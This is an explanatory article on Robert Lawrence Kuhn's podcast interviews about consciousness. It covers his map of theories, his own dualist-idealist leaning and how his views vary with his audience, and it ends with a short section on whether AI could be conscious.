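# Robert Lawrence Kuhn's podcast interviews on consciousness and AI

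## Who is Robert Lawrence Kuhn, and where has he been interviewed about consciousness?

Robert Lawrence Kuhn, born in New York in 1944, is the creator and host of *Closer To Truth*, an American public television series of conversations with scientists, philosophers and theologians. The series began in 2000 and was still running in 2026. Kuhn has a doctorate in anatomy and brain research from the University of California, Los Angeles. He made his living as an investment banker and also had a public career as a biographer of China's leaders and a commentator on them. In recent years he has also been a regular guest on other podcasts, where the hosts mostly ask him about consciousness and some ask whether an AI could be conscious.

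In Beauty At Work's *Yearning for Understanding with Dr. Robert Lawrence Kuhn (Part 1 of 2)*, Kuhn recalls wavering at fourteen or fifteen between astronomy, physics and philosophy, until he realised that people know anything in these fields only through their brains. So he decided to study the brain. In BatGap's *Robert Lawrence Kuhn Transcript*, he says that consciousness never came up in his four years of doctoral work in the 1960s. He had chosen neurophysiology over a doctoral offer from the parapsychologist J. B. Rhine at Duke University. Business and family then took him away from research, so he comes to interviews about consciousness with mostly reading and listening, on top of his old scientific training. He jokes that banking was a hobby he took up to pay for his interviews and television programmes. By his own count, he has done some 5,000 interviews and 360 programmes.

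### What Kuhn means by consciousness

Kuhn uses "consciousness" to mean only phenomenal consciousness, the felt inner side of experience. His stock examples are the smell of garlic cooking in olive oil and the sound of Mahler's Second Symphony. Perception, attention, wakefulness and intelligence may be related to it, but he is not trying to explain them. Some of the difference shows up in neurology. Kuhn told Rick Archer, the host of the BatGap interview, that damage to the reticular activating system, which governs sleep and waking, can leave a person permanently unconscious, whereas someone who loses a large part of the brain elsewhere may lose many abilities and still feel fully themselves. He also borrows the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. Kuhn describes access consciousness as the content of consciousness, which is looser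 than Block's own usage. For Block, a mental state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action.

"The hard problem" is the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the question of how physical states could fully explain felt experience. Kuhn introduces it by contrasting it with the "easy" problems, such as finding which part of the brain moves a pianist's fingers. These problems are very difficult in practice, but researchers know what an answer would look like. They don't agree on what would explain how the firing of cells could amount to the sound of the piano as the pianist hears it.

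Physicalism is the view that everything is physical, including consciousness. Kuhn treats the term as nearly synonymous with the older "materialism". When Archer objected that matter, examined finely enough, turns out to be only fields of probability, Kuhn replied that these fields are physical too because they are subject to the scientific method, and that the predictions of quantum mechanics hold to about eleven digits. He calls non-physical only what the scientific method could not study even in principle. Philosophers more often define the physical as what physics describes, or would describe once complete. Under Kuhn's definition, no experiment could ever confirm that consciousness is non-physical, but this follows from how he uses the word rather than from any discovery about minds.

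The physicalist Kuhn most likes to cite is David Papineau, who holds that a brain process and the experience that goes with it are the same thing. Kuhn sets this against Chalmers's zombie argument, which says that if we can conceive of a being exactly like Kuhn, able to fool his wife and his doctor, but with no inner experience, then experience must be something over and above the physical facts. Kuhn offers two comparisons on Papineau's behalf. The first is that we can conceive of a ball of spaghetti on Jupiter although there is none there. This doesn't answer Chalmers, because spaghetti *could* be on Jupiter and he needs only the possibility of zombies. The second comparison is stronger because it involves something conceivable but impossible. Someone who knows no astronomy can imagine the evening star destroyed and the morning star still shining, but that could never happen, since both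 are Venus.

Kuhn introduces the remaining positions with a joke, which he credits to Chalmers, about the career of a thinker on consciousness. The thinker starts out a materialist, finds that materialism can't account for consciousness, and becomes a dualist. Dualism is the view that mental substances or properties exist in addition to physical ones. Kuhn distinguishes a version with two kinds of stuff, such as body and soul, from one with a single kind of stuff that has both mental and physical properties. The first version has trouble explaining how soul and body interact. Descartes thought they met in the pineal gland, a small organ in the brain, but if physical events already have sufficient physical causes, there is nothing left for a soul to cause.

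So the thinker moves on to panpsychism, the view that consciousness is a basic feature of all matter. The Closer To Truth website that extends Kuhn's survey of theories defines it more carefully, as the view that the ultimate constituents of physics have phenomenal properties, or at least "proto-phenomenal" ones, from which experience could be built. John Searle, a philosopher who took consciousness to be a biological process, told Kuhn that this was like spreading a thin layer of jam over the whole universe. The joke ends with idealism, the view that consciousness is the fundamental reality and everything else derives from it. Kuhn knows a scientist who has gone most of the way, Christof Koch, who with Francis Crick began the modern search for the brain activity that accompanies consciousness. Koch now seriously entertains idealism. Kuhn calls such conversions quite rare.

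These labels don't indicate whether someone is religious. Kuhn's favourite examples are Peter van Inwagen, a Christian philosopher who believes human persons are wholly material, and Raymond Tallis, an atheist and former physician who believes they are not.

### The interviews and their records

Curt Jaimungal, who hosts the long-form podcast Theories of Everything, interviewed Kuhn on 10 May 2021. The episode, *Robert Lawrence Kuhn on Truth, Faith, Idealism, and God*, runs nearly two and a half hours and has more than thirty chapters, most of them on truth, logic, faith and arguments about God. One chapter title includes the word "consciousness", and none mentions AI. A passing remark about machines could easily have been left out of the titles, but AI was clearly not a main subject.

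When Kuhn talked to Jaimungal in 2021, he had not yet begun the work that later hosts invited him to discuss. That work, *A landscape of consciousness* (Kuhn, 2024), went online on 26 January 2024 and arranges theories of consciousness on a line running roughly from physicalist to non-physicalist. In Beauty At Work's *Yearning for Understanding with Dr. Robert Lawrence Kuhn (Part 2 of 2)*, Kuhn says he was invited to write it in late 2022, which was about a year and a half after the Jaimungal interview. He also names the news about AI consciousness as one of the things that made the survey worth writing. The 2021 interview is therefore evidence of how Kuhn thought before he surveyed the field, not of his later views on machines.

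Just before the article came out, Kuhn appeared in Five O'Clock with Theral Timpson's *"Closer To Truth" Host, Robert Lawrence Kuhn, on the Biggest Questions* (2023) to preview a new *Closer To Truth* series on the philosophy of biology, though the description begins with the question of whether brain and mind are the same thing.

After January 2024, the interviews focus mainly on the article, though the hosts have different interests. Tevin Naidu's podcast, Mind-Body Solution, is about the mind-body problem. The chapter titles in Chartable's *Robert Lawrence Kuhn* concern how the article came about, which theories Kuhn included and how the theorists reacted, with one chapter on his own view. The episode is from 2024, and Closer To Truth's *Closer To Conscious* (2025), a notice dated 23 January, still described it as recent. Hilary Lawson, who interviewed Kuhn for Philosophy For Our Times,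 is a post-realist who doubts that any theory, of consciousness or anything else, captures reality as it is. His doubt is relevant to the question in the title of Podbean's *Will we ever reach a conclusive, agreed-upon theory of consciousness?* (2025). John Michael Godier's Event Horizon, where Kuhn appeared in May 2025, deals mainly with space science and the far future. In 2026, Kuhn also discussed the range of theories with the philosopher Alex O'Connor on O'Connor's podcast, Within Reason.

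Several of the other shows lean towards the spiritual or religious. Archer's Buddha at the Gas Pump, known as BatGap, has more than 750 conversations, mostly with people who describe a spiritual awakening. Archer has meditated for 58 years and believes consciousness is the foundation of everything. The Essentia Foundation, which had Kuhn on its channel in 2025, exists to promote idealism. Roger Walsh and John Dupuy, the hosts of Deep Transformation, mix big questions with contemplative practice, and Dupuy co-founded a company that sells soundtracks for meditation. The time stamps for their episode *Robert Lawrence Kuhn (Part 1)* list a section on what kind of knowledge psychedelics and altered states offer. Brandon Vaidyanathan, who hosts Beauty at Work, is a sociologist interested in what beauty does for people's work. Two Templeton charities, which have long funded research on science and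 religion, sponsored the season in which Kuhn appeared.

Beauty at Work gives no date for its two episodes, but Kuhn's remarks suggest when the conversation took place. He tells Vaidyanathan that he met his wife sixty years ago that month, and he told Archer that he was nineteen when they met. Kuhn turned twenty in November 1964. He also refers to the article's publication in June as past. If he remembered both details about meeting his wife correctly, the conversation took place between June and early November 2024.

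| Date | Show and host | Main subjects | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 May 2021 | Theories of Everything, Curt Jaimungal | Truth, logic, faith, idealism, God | Summary and chapter titles |
| 21 December 2023 (listing) | Five O'Clock with Theral Timpson | Brain and mind, philosophy of biology | Episode description |
| 2024 | Mind-Body Solution, Tevin Naidu | The making of the article, Kuhn's own view | Chapter titles on Chartable |
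| June to November 2024 (inferred) | Beauty At Work, Brandon Vaidyanathan | Kuhn's life, the article, why theories of consciousness matter for AI and other questions | Full transcript, in two parts |
| 17 April 2025 | Deep Transformation, Roger Walsh and John Dupuy | The article, the growing number of theories, altered states | Show notes with time stamps |
| May 2025 | Event Horizon, John Michael Godier | Consciousness | Recording |
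| 2025 | Philosophy For Our Times, Hilary Lawson | Whether theorists will ever agree | Episode description on Podbean |
| 2025 | Essentia Foundation | Consciousness | Recording |
| 4 April 2026 | Buddha at the Gas Pump no. 752, Rick Archer | Science and spirituality, God, meditation, AI | Full transcript on BatGap |
| 2026 | Within Reason, Alex O'Connor | The range of theories | Recording |

The date of the Archer interview comes from BatGap's *752. Robert Lawrence Kuhn* (2026).

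The two full transcripts are the best sources in the table for Kuhn's exact words, though both contain errors. The Beauty at Work transcript appears to have been produced by speech-recognition software. It gives the name of Àlex Gómez-Marín, the neuroscientist who drew a one-page picture of the theories, as "Alex Thomas Moran", and turns "affective" theories of emotion into "effective" theories "of motion". The preview at the top of the second part also attributes to Vaidyanathan a passage that is clearly Kuhn's. The BatGap transcript is much cleaner, but it attributes to Archer a remark that consciousness seems unique in the universe, although the remark continues Kuhn's argument and refers back to something Kuhn had said earlier. Kuhn tells both hosts about his quarrel with a journal reviewer, his wife's verdict on his life's work and a grandmother in Bakersfield who watches the show with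 her grandson, so a story's appearance in both transcripts does not independently confirm it.

Kuhn's interviews are also hard to interpret because he adjusts his arguments to his audience. He told Archer that when he speaks to a group with a settled position, he usually takes the other side, arguing for physicalism among the spiritually inclined and for the ancient traditions among scientists. As a result, he said, people always mistake him for a supporter of the opposing view. He said explicitly that he was doing this in their conversation. Archer's views are very far from physicalism, so this interview, the longest and clearest record of Kuhn's recent views, probably makes him sound more physicalist than he is.

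## What does Kuhn tell interviewers about his map of theories?

Kuhn's map of theories began with a request for a short article. John Torday, a physiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, sat on the board of the journal *Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology*, which was planning a special issue on quantum consciousness, and he asked Kuhn to write the opening piece. Kuhn told Archer in the BatGap interview that he refused several times over three or four months because he was short of time and afraid of becoming obsessed. Then he decided that if he didn't do it now, he never would. He did become obsessed, and wrote from nine or ten at night until three or four in the morning for about fifteen months. He estimates that the job took twenty times the work he had feared.

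Kuhn said on Beauty At Work that his first draft, from March 2023, was a jumble of about 8,000 words. By June he had 55,000 words and submitted them. The anonymous reviewer liked the science, named a theory or two that Kuhn had missed and asked for a section on language. Kuhn had left language out because he thought it was a product of consciousness, not a source of it, but he agreed to add the section. The reviewer also suggested cutting the philosophy and theology because readers of a biophysics journal would not want them. Kuhn refused, though he told the reviewer that in his place he would have rejected the paper. He said he was going to do this once in his life and wanted to include the whole of human thinking, even if he had to publish it on his own. The journal accepted the article without cuts, but the special issue never appeared.

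Kuhn kept adding so much that the article went through peer review three times. Within days of the third review, the publisher, Elsevier, put it online, as its rules required. Kuhn had written about 125,000 words by then and was still adding more. He panicked and asked Elsevier to take the article down. Elsevier objected that it withdrew papers only for plagiarism or fraud, so people would suspect him of one or the other. He said he didn't care, and after about two weeks Elsevier took the article down. The article's printed dates mostly fit his account. The journal received it on 4 June 2023 and accepted it on 25 December, and Kuhn places the premature release in December. But the printed online publication date is 26 January 2024, so either he misremembers by a few weeks or that date belongs to a later version. The final text, in the August 2024 issue, has 175,000 words on 142 pages.

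While the article was online for those two weeks, strangers found it and wrote to complain about missing theories. Kuhn had never heard of some of these and had rejected others as absurd. In his interview for the Essentia Foundation, he gives the example of Rudolf Steiner, the Austrian founder of a spiritual movement called anthroposophy, whose account of the soul Kuhn could barely follow. Steiner's admirers wrote angry letters, and Kuhn spent two or three days writing about Steiner. He told Archer that he added 20 or 30 theories because of such letters, but told the Essentia Foundation that he added 15 or 20.

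### The layout

Kuhn places eight categories of theories on a single line, which he calls a "toy-model". Materialism comes first and is by far the largest category. It had ten subcategories in the article, including philosophical arguments, brain circuits, electromagnetic fields, computation, and the body's interactions with its surroundings. Non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental states are physical although no description of the brain's parts could fully explain them, comes second. The other six, in order, are quantum theories, integrated information theory, panpsychisms, monisms, dualisms and idealisms. Kuhn uses "monism" for theories on which mind and matter are two aspects of something more basic, though the word ordinarily covers any view on which reality is of one kind, including materialism and idealism.

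Two more categories come after the line, though Kuhn doesn't consider their contents full theories. One covers ideas drawn from anomalous or altered states, such as telepathy, near-death experiences, meditation and psychedelics. The other covers challenges to the whole exercise, such as doubts that the human mind can solve the problem.

Theories in the same category of Kuhn's map can make very different claims. He lists about twenty quantum theories and sorts them by where the quantum process happens. In some it happens inside the brain. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, for example, propose that consciousness arises from quantum events in microtubules, tiny protein tubes within cells. In others, consciousness belongs to the wider universe and only uses the brain. A third group treats quantum processes as part of the common root of mind and matter. Kuhn was long sceptical of all of them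 but says writing the article made him less so.

Kuhn places theories by what their authors call them. Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, identifies consciousness with the causal structure of a system whose parts form an integrated whole. Many critics consider this panpsychism, but Tononi and Koch deny it, so Kuhn gave the theory its own category. Global workspace theory, its best-known rival, holds that a mental state becomes conscious when it gains access to a network that broadcasts it across the brain. Kuhn lists it two levels down, among many neurobiological theories, and stresses that the difference in level doesn't reflect which theory is more likely to be true. By the same rule, he puts Galen Strawson under monism, though most philosophers call Strawson a panpsychist and Strawson calls himself the real materialist.

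This is courteous to the theorists, but it means that the boundaries between categories depend as much on their vocabulary as on their views. Kuhn acknowledged this to the Essentia Foundation, saying that if the chart were in ink, he could pour water on it and all the categories except materialism would smear together.

The website also has interactive charts, which place theories by a different method. Their designer, Deniz Cem Önduygu, explains in *Landscape of Consciousness* that two collaborators used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score each theory on a range from materialism to idealism and by the physical scale at which it operates. A theory's exact position in those charts is therefore a language model's estimate.

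### Admitting theories without ranking them

Kuhn wrote each entry by pretending for a night or two that the theory was his own and that he had to convince the world of it, and then he moved on to the next. Entries run from about 400 to 1,500 words, and he warns that length doesn't indicate merit, since some theories take longer to explain. His own view gets 72 words in the whole article. He also sends entries to living theorists for correction, though he told Archer that he had done this for only about a third. Önduygu, by contrast, describes the site's contents as authenticated by the theorists themselves. Most replies asked for small changes, but a few theorists told Kuhn that he had accurately described what they thought five years earlier.

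Kuhn presents every theory sympathetically, which is a virtue in a reference work. But he includes only as much criticism as clarity requires, so a reader can't learn from an entry how well the theory withstands objections.

Kuhn does judge theories when he decides which to include. In the article he asks that a theory clear "an arbitrary hurdle of rationality or conceivability". He compared this to the Overton window when speaking to Vaidyanathan, describing it as the range of opinions that a politician can voice without looking like a crank, and said that his own window was wider than most scientists'. He explains his criteria most fully in *What 350 different theories of consciousness reveal about reality* (Kuhn, 2025), a piece for New Scientist, where he says that he picked lesser-known theories for some combination of originality, rationality, coherence and "charm". Viewers have sent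 him hundreds of theories that he left out of the article. The website includes some of these in *Idealism Additional Theories*, a selection of unsolicited papers, which he says he reads with at least one eye "squinty skeptical".

The number of theories on Kuhn's map has grown quickly. The article's abstract doesn't include a count, but Kuhn told Vaidyanathan that the article had close to 200 main theories, or about 225 with their variants. Closer To Truth's *Landscape of Consciousness*, the website that continues the article, now has about 500, so the figure Kuhn gave Archer in April 2026 is already out of date.

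| Date | Source | Theories | Subcategories of materialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Beauty At Work | About 225 | 10 |
| 2025 | Essentia Foundation | 325 | 12 planned |
| October 2025 | Kuhn, in New Scientist | Over 350 | 12 |
| April 2026 | BatGap | Over 400, with about 50 waiting | Not given |
| Current website | Closer To Truth | About 500, some 450 with their own pages | 13 |

The entries behind these totals vary in scope and kind, so five hundred entries amount to fewer than five hundred competing answers. Kuhn's outline of the article has one entry for mind-brain identity theory in general and another for Papineau's version of it. Functionalism, a whole family of theories, counts as one entry, and so does Valerie Hardcastle's argument against sceptics of materialism, which is more a reply to critics than a theory. Kuhn himself says that several entries are only ways of thinking about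 consciousness, and that some theories overlap or work together.

### Do theories multiply as science advances?

Kuhn told the Essentia Foundation that three things struck him once he could see the whole map. The one he stresses most is that theories of consciousness multiply as brain science advances. He sees this as a flashing neon sign, because he knows of no other subject in which learning more has produced more theories. In other fields, he says, evidence reduces the number of theories. For example, the discovery of the cosmic microwave background in about 1965 strongly supported the big bang and undermined its rival, the steady state theory.

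He is also struck by the range of scales at which theorists locate consciousness, from subatomic events to cells, circuits, the electromagnetic field of the whole brain and the entire cosmos. This observation holds up well because it doesn't depend on how many theories he includes, and a handful of well-known ones would show it.

About half of the theories on Kuhn's map are materialist, although materialism is only one of its eight categories. Kuhn warns against treating this as evidence that materialism is true, because the imbalance comes from how science works. People who hold that consciousness is entirely physical can use experiments to work out the details, and there are many details to disagree about. Once someone brings in anything non-physical, they soon go beyond what experiments can settle and have less to elaborate.

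That is sensible, but the proportion of materialist theories also depends on which theories Kuhn chose to include. In the same interview he says that there are almost hundreds of versions of idealism and that he chose only a few because many repeat one another. If he had included idealist theories as readily as neurobiological ones, the materialist share would have been smaller.

His explanation of the materialist half also weakens his argument from the growing number of theories. If materialist theories are numerous because researchers can work with them, then their growth may mean only that there are more researchers. Kuhn says nobody mentioned consciousness during his doctorate in the 1960s. A subject that goes from almost no researchers to many will gain theories for a while, whether or not it is on the right track.

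The map couldn't show theories converging even if they were. Kuhn doesn't set out to verify or falsify theories, and he includes Aquinas and the *Dao De Jing* alongside living neuroscientists, so a theory stays on the map even when there is evidence against it. A map of cosmology made this way would still include the steady state theory. Much of the growth in his total also comes from finding old ideas. Kuhn added Steiner, who died in 1925, to the map in 2024 because of readers' letters rather than an advance in brain science.

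A review by the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the philosopher Tim Bayne gives Kuhn better support than the Landscape's total does, because it covers only neurobiological theories, which evidence should be able to eliminate. As he paraphrased it to Archer, the review covers twenty-odd theories and likewise contrasts other sciences, which falsify theories and converge as knowledge grows, with the study of consciousness, which seems to do the opposite. Kuhn mentions, though, that different surveys list 22 or 26 of these theories.

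Evidence that theories survive tests they should have failed would support Kuhn's case, and he comes close to offering some. Researchers have run experiments in which supporters of integrated information theory and of global workspace theory commit to opposing predictions in advance. Kuhn told the Essentia Foundation that no result would change his mind about integrated information theory, because he doesn't think its predictions capture what is essential to it. He added that Tononi and Koch might disagree. If Kuhn is right, the theory could survive any number of experiments, which would hinder agreement far more than a long list of theories would.

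In Mindscape's *AMA February 2026* (2026), where the physicist Sean Carroll answers listeners' questions, Ken Wolfe cited the Landscape's more than 350 theories as a sign that the field is not even converging. He asked whether we are as far from understanding consciousness as the alchemists were from the laws of physics. Carroll agreed that the question is far from settled but said that nobody can know how far away the answer is, and that someone might find it tomorrow. Scientific progress, he said, is less predictable than people tend to expect, and attempts to forecast it have never gone well. He added that researchers know vastly more about the brain than they did a century ago, and he thinks it plausible that some of today's ideas are good ones. He did not address the number of theories.

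Kuhn told Archer that the growing number of theories is "a signal that we are not going to converge". When Archer asked whether he meant ever, Kuhn said it depends on whether consciousness is wholly physical. If it is, he is certain that science will eventually explain it, though perhaps not for hundreds of years. If any part of it is non-physical, he thinks people in their present state will never reach a consensus, because no experiment could settle the matter. His prediction that theorists will not converge therefore comes from his suspicion that consciousness is partly non-physical, not from the number of theories.

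## What does Kuhn say he has learned, and what does he believe?

Kuhn calls his suspicion about consciousness an intuition and doesn't claim he can prove it. In May 2021, Curt Jaimungal interviewed him on Theories of Everything and spent about forty minutes on such beliefs and whether holding them takes faith. The episode's summary and chapter titles list the topics but not Kuhn's answers.

Kuhn and Jaimungal discussed what truth is, whether someone could get closer to it without knowing what it is, and which logic is correct. Classical logic treats every statement as true or false, intuitionistic logic counts a statement as true only if there is a proof of it, and fuzzy logic allows degrees of truth. Arguing for any of these already relies on some logic, which may be why Jaimungal turned next to faith in logic itself, and then to physicalism and idealism. According to one chapter title,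 if nobody can refute either, choosing between them is a matter of faith. The wording is Jaimungal's, and the record doesn't show whether Kuhn agreed.

Kuhn said something similar in his 2025 interview for the Essentia Foundation, where he argued that every theory of consciousness requires a leap of faith somewhere. Panpsychists assume that traces of experience in particles can combine into a single mind, and idealists assume that one universal consciousness can split into many. In Kuhn's view, materialists also start with a leap, the assumption that physical states can account for mental ones, though they think they are only following the science. He wants people to say where they make their leap, and he doesn't mean this as an insult.

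But Kuhn uses "leap of faith" to mean both an unsolved problem and a conviction that goes beyond the evidence. A neuroscientist can adopt physicalism as a working hypothesis and drop it if it fails. People can also lean towards a view without committing to it, as Kuhn does when he puts a percentage on his own doubts about materialism. So even if nobody can refute physicalism or idealism, choosing one needn't be an act of faith.

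Near the end of the 2021 interview, Jaimungal asked whether Kuhn was any closer to truth. In later interviews, Kuhn begins his answer by citing his wife Dora, a concert pianist. She says that he has thought about these questions every day for sixty years, that she has never thought about them at all, and that they are both exactly where they were when they met. He told Vaidyanathan on Beauty At Work that, as far as answers go, he couldn't argue with that very much. He claims to have gained a deep understanding of the questions and the alternatives, in which he says he "luxuriates". He told Archer in the BatGap interview that he could argue any side of any of these issues. Vaidyanathan quoted G. K. Chesterton's remark that the point of opening the mind, like the mouth, is to shut it again on something solid. He suggested that Kuhn's dissatisfaction with some guests' answers was a step towards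 an answer of his own, but Kuhn wasn't sure that it was.

Kuhn thinks there is one ultimate reality, and he rejects the idea that each theory is true in its own world. He jokes that his map of theories has one theory too few. He also rejects the argument that our brains can't understand consciousness because they evolved to escape predators. The same brains, he replies, have worked out so much about the early universe.

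His most specific lesson is that every theory of consciousness is an identity theory. Each theorist eventually has to say that some particular thing *is* consciousness, such as a brain circuit, an electromagnetic field or a quantum event. Kuhn then asks why that thing and not another. He told the Essentia Foundation that all such claims sound ridiculous to him, and that idealism perhaps does best because it makes consciousness the fundamental thing and stops there. He accepts that idealism stops there by definition, but a physicalist can also stop at an identity. Nobody asks why the evening star is the morning star, and Papineau would say the same about a brain process and an experience. Kuhn's question is a good test of whether theorists mean what they say, but it doesn't give idealism much of an advantage.

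### Two senses of scientific thinking

Kuhn distinguishes the scientific method from what he calls a "scientific way of thinking". The scientific method, for him, means observation or experiment, replication in different laboratories, and theories that evidence could falsify. He confines it to the physical world, including whatever physics has yet to discover. He thinks the scientific way of thinking applies to anything, including God. It requires people to set out each step of an argument and to mark the steps that rest on faith. His ideal is the mathematical proof, in which someone can check every line.

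He gave Archer an example from the philosopher John Leslie, with whom he edited a book on why anything exists. God could know an infinite number of things, such as the weight of every carrot in an endless line, and still not know that rutabagas exist. Knowing everything is therefore more than knowing infinitely many things. No experiment could test this, but it clarifies what believers mean by calling God omniscient.

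Much of this is ordinary analytic philosophy, as Kuhn says. Such reasoning can expose a missing step or a contradiction, but it can't show that a consistent idea is true. If idealism and dualism are both consistent, the scientific way of thinking gives no reason to prefer either.

The other half of the distinction, that the scientific method doesn't apply to anything non-physical, is harder to defend. Experimenters need effects that occur often enough to count, but they don't need to know in advance what kind of thing causes them. If a non-physical mind could move a dial even slightly more often than chance, experimenters could measure the difference.

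Kuhn told the Essentia Foundation that he believes some psychic phenomena are real and break physical law, which would rule out materialist theories, but that the scientific method can't demonstrate them. He likes to quote the parapsychologist Dean Radin, who said on the first series of *Closer To Truth* that the best psychic in the world would still lose all his money in Las Vegas, only more slowly than other people. Kuhn takes this to mean that the phenomenon may lie partly outside the method's reach. But given enough bets, a statistician could detect that someone was losing money more slowly than chance predicts. Radin thinks that experiments have detected psychic effects. If they haven't, the simplest explanation is that there is nothing to detect, and Kuhn can avoid that conclusion by saying that the effects are real but can't be demonstrated scientifically.

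### What Kuhn believes

Kuhn didn't want to include his own view in his article on theories of consciousness. He thought his view didn't matter, and he feared that readers would suspect him of slanting the other entries to support it. But readers of the version Elsevier released too early complained that they couldn't find his view, and some warned him that leaving it out would look like a hidden agenda. So he added it, using 39 words in the text and 33 in a footnote. He told Vaidyanathan that this small share of the article reflected how little his opinion mattered.

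When the Essentia Foundation's interviewer pressed him for his own view, Kuhn described it as a mash-up of dualism and idealism. He is a dualist about the world as it is now, in that he thinks the physical and the non-physical are both real and that the physical world would exist even if no mind perceived it. He leans towards idealism because he thinks the non-physical explains why there is a physical world at all, though it did not necessarily exist earlier in time. He said the view was hard to grab, like jello, and declined to defend it.

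In the footnote, Kuhn says that if the mash-up is wrong, he would turn first to a theory that involves quantum physics, and then to eliminativism or illusionism, the view that consciousness as people ordinarily think of it doesn't exist and is a trick of the brain. He expects people to think he is nuts for going from one extreme to the other. But the move may be logical, because someone who can't believe that any physical process is identical with felt experience has to either add something non-physical or deny that felt experience is what it seems. Kuhn doesn't give this reason, but it would explain why the usual neurobiological theories aren't even among his fallbacks.

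Kuhn told the Essentia Foundation that he has very low confidence in his own theory but is 92 per cent sure materialism is wrong. He told Archer that his intuition was one of 400 hypotheses and that he gave it no special credence. These statements are hard to reconcile, because someone who gave the intuition no special credence would have no reason to be 92 per cent sure that materialism is wrong.

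Kuhn used to be 98 per cent confident that materialism is false. He says that the success of a medical procedure in his family moved him slightly towards physicalism, because it showed him how much potential there is in the physical world. He called the percentages silly, so they aren't a reliable measure, but taken literally they show more than a slight change. The odds he gives against materialism fell from 49 to 1 to about 12 to 1. Archer drew the opposite lesson from the same story, which he thought showed an intelligence at work throughout nature. The story doesn't give much support to either view. Dualists already accept that conscious life depends on intricate biology, and the procedure didn't test whether biology is enough.

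Kuhn's leaning goes back to a thought he had as a teenager and published in 1969. He asks whether a being that can conceive of eternity should be denied it, and feels that the answer must be no. Archer replied that he could conceive of leaping tall buildings in a single bound. The objection is fair, and Kuhn's own example of a ball of spaghetti on Jupiter makes the same point. Kuhn admits that the thought is emotional and may be irrational, so by his own account his leaning is closer to a wish than to an argument. He told the Essentia Foundation that he hopes to survive death as an individual rather than dissolve into an ocean of consciousness. But he repeatedly tells Archer "I won't fool myself," and he insists that his hopes are no guide to what is true.

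### Reading a guest who argues the other side

Kuhn often argues against his audience, which makes his stated views harder to interpret. He told Vaidyanathan with some pride that one viewer commented on a *Closer To Truth* video that he was a closet atheist trying to undermine believers, and about thirty comments later another called him a closet theist trying to convert the unsuspecting.

He made some of his strongest statements against materialism to the idealists of the Essentia Foundation, although keeping strictly to the habit would have made him sound like a physicalist there. He was more guarded with Archer, whose audience is just as spiritual. He told the Essentia Foundation that he believes some psychic phenomena are real, but later, in April 2026, he told Archer that he was uncertain and called the evidence "questionable and weak". He may have changed his mind, or he may have been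 playing his usual part with only one of the hosts.

It is therefore safer to rely on what Kuhn repeats, since a reader can't correct for the habit by assuming he always leans a little more towards the non-physical than he says. He told both hosts that he suspects consciousness is partly non-physical, that this is only an intuition and that he has lately become slightly less sure of it. Both hosts were sympathetic to the suspicion, so he was not just contradicting them, though he may have been agreeing out of politeness.

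### Should a student of consciousness meditate?

Kuhn doesn't meditate and has never taken psychedelics, though he offers two hours of intense table tennis as his equivalent. Archer asked him whether he could think of any other science in which researchers could experience what they study but were content to understand it intellectually. Kuhn replied that ordinary consciousness is already the strangest thing in the universe, and is what a theory has to explain. He said alcohol, psychedelics and meditation distort or modify it but don't give him a richer sense of the problem.

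Archer objected to the word "distort". He compared the mind to a mirror and said alcohol muddies it whereas meditation cleans it. Kuhn conceded that emptying the mind could give someone a sense of pure awareness, and said he sometimes tries this when he can't sleep. When Archer asked whether he had experienced pure awareness or only understood it, Kuhn said he had a concept of it, and later said he had a slight experience of it too. But he didn't think even an hour of it would help him choose between theories. Archer thought it might, because some theories would begin to look superficial.

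Archer's question is easy to answer, because nobody expects an epilepsy researcher to want seizures. Consciousness differs from epilepsy in that people know it from the inside, but Kuhn already knows it that way. He is also right that a vivid experience doesn't show what caused it. He told Vaidyanathan that he wouldn't trust a mystical experience if he had one, just as he doesn't believe in the black spot he sees when he puts a finger in his eye. A feeling of merging with a universal consciousness could come from such a consciousness or from an unusual brain state, and might feel the same either way.

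Kuhn is less convincing when he says that meditation adds nothing to the problem. If some meditators are aware without being aware of anything in particular, a theory that defines consciousness by its content faces a serious objection. Someone has to meditate to provide evidence of this, but researchers needn't all do it themselves. They could study meditators' reports and brain scans, which Kuhn accepts as legitimate science.

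### Will theorists ever agree?

Kuhn told Archer that science will eventually explain consciousness if it is wholly physical, and that theorists will never agree if it isn't. He is "100% sure" that science will succeed in the first case, and thinks AI will then become conscious too. In the second case, he compares theorists to religions, which keep splitting because nothing can settle their disputes. He doubts that an AI or a visiting alien would help much. By his own figure of 92 per cent, permanent disagreement is by far the more likely outcome.

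Kuhn is too confident about the physical case. If every claim that some physical process is consciousness sounds ridiculous to him now, more data about the process may not make the claim sound less ridiculous. Colin McGinn, whom Kuhn includes on his map, thinks that consciousness is a natural phenomenon but that human minds aren't built to understand how the brain produces it. Kuhn's appeal to the success of cosmology doesn't refute McGinn's view, because cosmologists have never had to explain felt experience.

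The other half of Kuhn's forecast, that a non-physical theory would never persuade everyone, is also doubtful, because people can agree without experiments. Mathematicians do, and Kuhn treats their proofs as the model of clear thinking. Philosophers have been much worse at reaching agreement, so he may well be right, but his conclusion doesn't follow from the limits of the scientific method alone.

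Waiting would not settle which half of the forecast applies either, because Kuhn sets no deadline for the physical theory. If theorists were still arguing in a thousand years, consciousness might be non-physical or the work might be unfinished. But Kuhn believes, "with no proof whatsoever", that either life after death or some transformation of the universe will eventually make things clear. In that case, he told Archer, the two of them will meet and Archer will say "I told you so".

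## What does Kuhn say about whether AI could be conscious?

Kuhn rarely answers this question with a plain yes or no. He says the answer depends on what consciousness is, as do the answers to questions about free will, life after death and "virtual immortality" (uploading a mind to a non-biological medium so that it outlives the body). Anyone with an opinion on these matters therefore relies on a theory of consciousness. People who deny this, he said in his 2025 Essentia Foundation interview, "just have an assumed theory of consciousness". When Vaidyanathan suggested on Beauty At Work in 2024 that people smuggle a theory in, Kuhn agreed and added that they don't even know they're doing it. He doesn't mind people having opinions about AI, but he wants them to know which theory they are assuming.

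A machine could feel something only if it had what feeling consists in or depends on. Theories of consciousness disagree about what that is, so anyone who says whether a machine could have it has to take sides, at least roughly.

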